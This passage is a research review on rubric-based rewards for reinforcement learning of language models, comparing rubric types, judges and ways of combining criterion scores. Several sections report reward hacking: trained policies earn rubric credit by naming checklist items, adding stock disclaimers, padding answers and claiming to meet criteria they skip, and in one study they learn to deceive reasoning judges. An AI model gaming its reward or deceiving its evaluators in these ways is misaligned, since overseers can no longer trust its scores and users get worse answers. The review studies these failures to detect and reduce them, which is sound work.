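If rubrics help by adding structure, the same short list of criteria might work for every prompt. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions from web documents, and each question had a reference answer and about 11 weighted criteria. Around a quarter of the criteria were penalties for particular faults. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same questions under four different rewards, with Qwen3-32B as the judge each time. One reward used a general rubric of broad criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

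| What the judge uses | Knowledge, maths and code (four tests) | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 57.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| One general rubric | 57.9 | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Question-specific rubrics | 58.6 | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Reference answer | 56.5 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |

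The general rubric raised the average from 49.53 to 51.79, and question-specific rubrics raised it to 52.69. The general rubric, which contains no information about the question, therefore produced 72% of the gain seen with question-specific rubrics. The remaining 0.9 points could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (50.4 to 53.2 and 51.3 to 54.0) overlap for about two-thirds of their width.

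Almost all of the advantage comes from IFEval. Without it, the four averages are within 0.8 points of each other, with the general rubric slightly ahead. Li and colleagues say the IFEval gain arises because a rubric can treat each constraint in an instruction separately. Rubrics can do this, but the training questions ask about the content of documents, and few are likely to set word counts or formats. Policies trained with the other rewards may have learned habits that break such instructions. The policy whose reward was based on a reference answer almost certainly did, because it scored only 10.5 on IFEval.

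Surprisingly, training on question-specific rubrics gave the worst of the four results on HealthBench, which is itself graded by rubric. It scored three points below the judge with no criteria, and here the confidence intervals don't overlap. The reference answer did best by a wide margin. The healthcare gains that the paper's abstract lists among its largest are over continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, not over a judge without criteria. Evidently, a policy trained on rubrics doesn't always have an advantage on a test graded by rubric. The training criteria also have to resemble the test's, and rubrics about facts in a web document may not resemble what physicians look for in a health conversation.

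Other experiments are less favourable to general lists. In the RLCF comparison, the four fixed qualities achieved 37% of the checklist's average gain over the teacher without criteria, or 45% with length-controlled AlpacaEval scores. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list, which covered correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, and they conclude that effective training requires prompt-specific rubrics. However, they scored the fixed list with explicit aggregation and equal weights, while their best method used implicit aggregation, so part of the difference may be due to the scoring method.

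### Both judges draw on the same reference

*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the fairest comparison of judging with and without a rubric, though only as a baseline for another method. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 500 steps, using Qwen3-14B as the judge. In one arm, the judge reads the reference answer and gives a score from 1 to 10. In the other, Qwen3-14B first turns the question and reference answer into a rubric, and the judge then gives one overall score using the rubric in place of the reference. Both arms therefore use the same judge model and draw on the same reference answer.

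| Test | How it is graded | Untrained | Judge with reference | Judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Correct answer | 60.6 | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| SciBench | Correct answer | 69.1 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| PIQA | Correct answer | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| RaR-Science | Rubric | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| ResearchQA | Rubric | 64.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| RubricHub | Rubric | 50.8 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| Average | | 65.9 | 69.2 | 69.6 |

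With the information matched, the rubric's advantage is 0.4 points. It comes entirely from the three tests graded by rubric, where the rubric policy is ahead by 1.1 points on average. On the other three, it is behind by 0.3 points. It gained half a point on one set of medical questions with fixed answers and lost two points on another. Each rubric-graded score is based on one answer to each of about 500 questions, so even the 1.1-point lead may be due to chance.

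This result suggests that when a judge has a good reference answer, rewriting it as a list adds little. Structure could still help where no reference answer exists, which is the situation RLCF was designed for.

Gu and colleagues' main method, rubric-conditioned self-distillation, uses no judge. A fixed copy of the model receives the rubric, and the policy learns to match the copy's next-word probabilities. The researchers tested how much the rubric's content mattered by substituting worse rubrics.

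| Rubric | Average over the six tests |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 65.9 |
| The same general rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| A rubric for a different question | 70.0 |
| Half of the right rubric | 70.2 |
| The right rubric | 70.6 |

A rubric for the wrong question produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points. The researchers suggest that the model made up for bad rubrics by using the reference answer, but they describe a method in which the model receives only the question and the rubric. Whatever the cause, a gain over an untrained policy is not evidence that the criteria were good. Studies that train with a judge could use the same control by giving the judge criteria from another prompt, but none of the five did.

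### Comparing answers against listing criteria

Pairwise judging may also account for some of the gains credited to rubrics. Chen and colleagues write in their survey that ablations by Jia and colleagues (2026) confirm that the comparison mechanism, not the rubric's content, drives the gains, but they give no figures for these ablations. The work is evidently *Open Rubric System*, in which a judge bases its criteria on the differences between two answers. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that criteria are useless, because that system derives them from the comparison.

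Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied correlated errors, report results on a closely related question in *MatrixReward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria for each prompt after seeing four ranked answers. Four of the study's many arms combine either scoring or comparing answers with either one overall verdict or one verdict per criterion.

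| Arm | Judging | Verdicts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each answer alone | Overall | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| GDPO | Each answer alone | Per criterion | 67.6 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| RRC-SCR | Pairs of answers | Overall | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward | Pairs of answers | Per criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

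Having the judge compare answers instead of scoring each one alone adds about seven points, while separate verdicts on each criterion add about one. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, comparing adds around ten points, and separate verdicts add 1.8 when the judge compares answers and nothing when it scores them alone. Separate verdicts also require more calls to the judge, with MatrixReward making 112 for each group of eight answers and RRC-SCR making 28. The gain from separate verdicts also depends on an unusual way of combining them. With an ordinary weighted average of the win rates on each criterion, MatrixReward scored 59.8, two points below a single overall comparison.

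It's unclear whether any of these arms lacked a rubric. The RRC-SCR judge gave its overall preference with the criteria in view. According to the main text, the GRPO judge also used the rubrics, but the appendix mentions only a single holistic score. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of judging each criterion separately than about the effect of having a rubric. The arms also turn verdicts into rewards differently, and GDPO normalises each criterion separately before adding them up.

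The seven-point gain from comparing answers has the same weakness as a rubric policy's gain on a rubric benchmark, because some of the tests resemble the training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use pairwise comparisons, and the model that judged the training answers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also judged these tests. Training with overall comparisons instead of overall scores raised results on AlpacaEval by 19.8 points and Arena-Hard by 6.9, but on WildBench by only 0.4 and WritingBench by 1.0.

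## Trained policies judged without the rubric

Some checks are stricter than most of the tests above because they measure something that training did not directly reward. On these checks, rubric-trained policies often improve at first and then get worse while their rubric scores keep rising. In some medical runs, judges that read the answers without the rubric preferred the policy from before rubric training.

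### Two sources of reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which the reward rises while true quality falls, also happens without rubrics. In the best-known demonstration, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* recounts that they also tracked a second, "gold" reward that the policy was not trained on, and that this reward rose and then fell during training.

A rubric-based reward can diverge from answer quality in two ways. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, such as by accepting "the Moon goes through phases" as an explanation of the lit half. Or the rubric may omit something that matters to quality, as the Moon rubric omits warmth.

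Some definitions cover only the first problem. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in a judge, write its score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking then means that training increases $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$. This formula has no separate term for a gap in the rubric, which even a perfect judge would leave open.

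### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score had to come from the judges.

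Of the two training judges compared, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly passes that should have been fails. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel judges rejected.

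| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved by the panel's standard. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the judge passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both models.

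*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, during training, a policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between answers to those prompts.

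The difference between Mahmoud and colleagues' two training judges also appeared on HealthBench. The untrained policy scored 21.4. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the score to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, but it fell to 27.7 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. On this test, the weaker judge's errors erased about a fifth of the policy's peak gain, but the policy still scored higher than before training.

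Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compute how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would if it could see the rubric. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked. But $\Delta$ measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

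### Better by the rubric, worse without it

To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers compared answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained policy on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Neither verdict was a tie on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

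The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes results from repeating the test on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts, untrained | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
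| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The science policies declined less than the medical ones. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, their overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weaker training judge and 0.31 with the stronger one, compared with 2.26 and 0.95 in medicine. The stronger judge cut the decline by more than half in both fields but did not eliminate it. Even the science policy trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

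The criteria that improved most help to explain the reversal. The next table shows the share of each kind that the medical policy satisfied.

| What the criterion requires | Share of rubric weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| State a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
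| Use a given style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contain no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoid something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was on including safety disclaimers, which the policy can do with a stock sentence. It did worse only at avoiding things. The average length of its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria requiring something to be present tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the rubric's emphasis caused the decline.

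The judges without the rubric still had instructions about what to value. Besides giving the ratings above, they were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Writing long lists with several errors is close to the trained policy's main fault. A reader who values thoroughness might weigh the two answers differently.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Excluding ties, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of those prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other policies and judges, but attributed it mainly to adding up criteria, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision.

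### Hiding criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick more easily if the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore hides a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and computes the reward as the usual weighted average over the rest. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

On average, hiding criteria only rescales an answer's lead over the rest of its group, before GRPO normalises the scores. But it also adds noise to that lead, with variance

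$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $f$ is the share hidden, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on it. The noise is greatest for an answer that is ahead on one heavily weighted criterion, and smaller for one that is slightly ahead on many. This should slow the learning of single tricks more than general improvement, though the researchers present the argument only as intuition.

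The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. During training, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard (medicine) or ResearchQA (science). These tests use rubrics that the policy had not trained on, so they are independent of the training rubric, but they could miss a fault that rubrics in general tend to miss.

Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve, so it can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. The researchers acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce this pattern.

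The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, when hacking had set in.

| Policy and domain | No criteria hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

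The gains in science are larger and more convincing than those in medicine. The researchers ran almost every setting only once. They repeated the 4B medical run with half of the criteria hidden, and it scored 23.1 the second time, about the same as with no dropout. The 3-point gain in the table could therefore be chance.

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. With half of the criteria hidden, the 8B science policy lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were close, at 69.8% and 67.5%. Stopping training at the peak would help more than dropout, but it requires tracking the stronger judge's score, and that judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout requires no extra judge calls and left the full rubric score on the training prompts almost unchanged.

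Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and the method hides each with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons. However, the largest gain came from one pair of 4B medical runs, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair.

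### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Another way to delay over-optimisation is to make the rubric better at ranking the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason for concentrating on them. When training maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

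A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, so the policy moves further. The exponential makes high-scoring answers much more probable. Suppose that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the rewards are spread in the same way, and that an answer with reward $u$ has true quality $q(u)$. The trained policy's expected quality is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

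With $\beta = 0.1$, ranking the best tenth of answers in reverse lowers quality about 8,100 ($e^9$) times as much as ranking the worst tenth in reverse. Reversing the best tenth lowers quality by only 0.01 here, but by 0.08 when $\beta$ is 0.01, so misranking the best answers matters most when training pushes the policy hard.

The derivation assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards. This rules out a judge that favours length or a confident tone, so the result applies to only one kind of faulty reward.

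To rank the best answers more accurately, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two high-scoring answers to a prompt and asked it to revise the rubric so that the two would score differently. In one medical example, both answers earned 18 of 20 points for diagnosing a dangerous blood clot near the brain. The revised rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

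The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B without seeing a rubric. In health, the trained policy's win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics revised over four rounds using answers from a range of strong models. In finance, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with one pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Rubrics revised with four varied pairs delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it, probably because they still missed many differences between answers. On pairs of strong answers, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to only 47.9%, with ties counted as errors.

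### How direct judges and scalar models compare

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on scalar reward models, so their health experiment is one of the few side-by-side comparisons. They trained each scalar model on pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4.1. The answers came from the policy itself, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both.

| Reward | Win rate judged without a rubric | HealthBench |
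|---|---|---|
| Scalar, policy's own answers | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Scalar, stronger model's answers | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Scalar, both | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubrics revised with four varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 |

The initial rubrics did no better than the best scalar models, while the revised rubrics beat all of them on both measures. But the scalar models used an 8B Llama model and at most about 10,000 labelled pairs, whereas GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. The revised rubrics also drew on answers from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the pairs and judged the win rates, so only HealthBench comes close to being an independent measure, and it also grades by rubric. The table gives one result per policy and doesn't show which reward a policy would exploit sooner.

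*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct judges with and without rubrics over long training runs. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores. They then used these judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the results.

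All the judges that gave a score without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking, whether they had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies trained with these judges eventually got top scores from their own judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall, but a penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not prevent it.

The researchers then gave the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B. The judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87.8 to 89.7 (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100), but the policies still exploited the judge in much the same way. The judge saw the rubric but gave only one overall score, so judging each criterion separately might have worked differently.

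Liu and colleagues read the answers of policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what the user asked. These judges had at first seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' marks from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising. The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, an 8B policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5.

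These two studies therefore don't show that direct judges or scalar models resist reward hacking better than rubrics do. In both, the model that set the standard also helped to create the rewards, so the standard isn't fully independent. Gunjal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues used some tests with fixed correct answers, which are more independent because persuasive wording can't make a wrong answer correct. But those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and are weak evidence about the quality of open-ended advice.

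### Whether to trust a judge without a rubric

Liu and colleagues' experiment also shows that a policy's score from a judge without a rubric can rise while its answers become useless. Such judges can disagree even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them compared rubric-trained policies with the untrained Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained policy, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

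| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judge models lead to opposite conclusions. Both were prompted to consider usefulness, relevance, the user's circumstances and needless length, and they may have weighed these differently.

In medicine, though, both judges preferred the untrained policy, as did the three judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. These five models come from four developers, so the reversal is unlikely to be peculiar to one model. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, as their instructions encouraged them to do.

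Rubric training sometimes passes this kind of check. In writing, both judges almost always chose the trained policy. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains from rubric training on a retrieval task also held up when two judges from different model families scored the results without rubrics. The researchers treat the judges' disagreement on about 12% of items as a sign that they score independently. This is weak evidence, since two judges with the same bias could also disagree that often.

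Comparisons with human experts only partly support the panel. When judging whether an answer met a single criterion, the panel's three models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. But the medical reversal depends on choosing the better of two whole answers, which is a different task. A blind comparison of the two policies' answers by physicians would test the reversal more directly.

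## Experiments on how criterion scores are combined

In medicine, more of the harm from rubric training seems to come from adding up the criterion scores than from the criteria themselves. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained policies on identically worded medical criteria but changed how it turned the judge's verdicts into a reward, and the answers changed a great deal. Other teams have tried new weights, links between criteria, and statistical models of the verdicts, mostly with gains of a few points.

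### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric has one critical criterion, which requires the answer to say when to seek urgent care and has a weight of 3. It also has four easy criteria, each with a weight of 1, for mentioning fluids, light clothing, taking the temperature and calling a doctor later.

| Answer | Criteria met | Weighted sum | All must hold | Lexicographic rank |
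|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Critical one only | 0.43 | 0 | 3 |
| B | Four easy ones | 0.57 | 0 | 4 |
| C | Critical one and two easy ones | 0.71 | 0 | 2 |
| D | All five | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sum ranks B above A, although B leaves out what the parent most needs to know. If an answer must meet all five criteria to score, A, B and C all get zero, and a group of answers without D provides no training signal for GRPO. A lexicographic rule compares answers on the critical criterion first and uses the easy ones only to break ties. A weighted sum gives the same order if the critical criterion weighs more than all the others combined, here more than 4.

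Yu and colleagues use a rule that falls between these. An answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and otherwise keeps its weighted sum. In the example, B would drop to zero and the other scores would stay the same.

The rules also give a policy different incentives. Suppose a policy meets the critical criterion with probability 0.1 and each easy one with probability 0.9, independently. Under the weighted sum, a small increase in the probability of meeting the critical criterion raises the expected reward by 0.43 times that increase, compared with 0.14 times for an easy one. If all five must hold, the multiplier is the product of the other four probabilities, which is 0.66 for the critical criterion and 0.07 for an easy one. But if the policy met each easy criterion with probability 0.2, the multiplier for the critical one would be only 0.0016,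 and the reward would provide almost no learning signal.

### The same medical criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. A language model rewrites each group as a short description ending in a "failure clause", which names something that makes the whole group fail. For a training prompt from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The first group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the reward is a weighted sum of those verdicts, so passing one group can still make up for failing another.

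The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, three times for each reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policies on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Physicians wrote these criteria, which were not used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
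|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
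| Weighted sum, reweighted criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When the researchers repeated the training and saved checkpoints, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. The policy trained on the weighted sum replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

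Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and one overall score for the whole list recovered 10.7, about as much as ProRubric. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, falling from 62.5 to 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score. Partial credit worked as well as all-or-nothing verdicts, so strictness doesn't explain the improvement. In all the better rewards, the judge no longer scores each criterion separately.

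Every policy trained by reinforcement learning scored below the untrained model on appropriateness. Only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, raised the score, to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Those examples were the best of six samples by rubric score, so a rubric can help select training data even when its summed score is a harmful reward. Fine-tuning lowered performance on other measures, including a loss of 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test.

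The other controls make length and simple reweighting unlikely explanations, though neither control is complete. Halving the response limit shortened answers by 42% and barely changed appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, but ProRubric's were longer and scored better. The reweighting control tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight. Critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the total, so if all weights had started equal, they would have held about 38% of the positive weight after the change. Other criteria could therefore still offset failures on critical ones, and the researchers did not test a lexicographic rule.

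The usual KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting policy, helped the weighted sum only by nearly stopping learning. At the strongest setting, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was 28.4, less than two points above the untrained model. ProRubric did better with a moderate penalty, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. A developer who cares about both measures might prefer that policy to the one trained without a penalty.

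In another experiment, the researchers added a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, without lowering coverage. With the same addition, ProRubric reached 43.1 and its overall score reached 44.1. Because the new criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria check, the researchers don't count it as part of their method. The result still suggests that some of the harm attributed to adding up scores comes from gaps in the rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues blamed.

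These results depend on DeepSeek's judgment. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62 (balanced F1), close to the average physician's 0.65, but it was weaker on complex responses. Two other judges also scored the weighted-sum policy below the untrained model. With one of them, Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the drop was smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8. Doubao-lite scored the policy trained on one overall score at 77.8, almost the same as the untrained model.

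### Testing a reward by editing answers

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before they trained a policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, making the kinds of changes that trained policies make, and scored the answers again. The table shows the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | One overall score | ProRubric |
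|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a policy gains far more by mentioning one extra item than it loses by omitting its most important advice. Grouping removes that gain, and ProRubric also penalises the needless test.

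None of the four rewards penalises the missing recommendation much, although ProRubric was designed to prevent that fault. Perhaps many of the original answers had already failed the relevant group of criteria and so had no credit to lose. A developer could still use this inexpensive test to compare ways of combining scores before paying for a training run.

### Differences between fields

The researchers compared fields by scoring answers to 200 prompts from each field on four general criteria: dealing with the main request first, adapting to the user, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change in scores from the untrained model.

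| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Results for dialogue were much like those for medicine, and giving the original list one overall score recovered most of the loss. In science, changing only how the scores were combined recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria mattered too. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by naming a term. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item left the reward unchanged. The policy could still increase its reward by adding correct but unrequested material.

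The weighted sum did no harm on writing tasks, and the researchers don't know why. The fields differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, which have about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other fields. Four fields are too few to separate the effects of these two differences. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), a science test that rewards broad coverage.

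A judge that gives one overall verdict can also let strengths make up for faults. DeepSeek strongly preferred the weighted-sum policy's science answers to the untrained model's. Yet when it judged the preferred answers on padding alone, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Completeness apparently outweighed the extra length in its overall verdicts.

### Readable scores against better policies

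These experiments found a trade-off between interpretability and policy training. A weighted sum of separate verdicts is the easiest reward to trace to individual criteria, but in medicine it trained the least appropriate policies. Giving the judge the same written criteria and asking for one overall score worked better, but that score can't be traced in the same way. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found implicit aggregation more effective and explicit aggregation easier to interpret.

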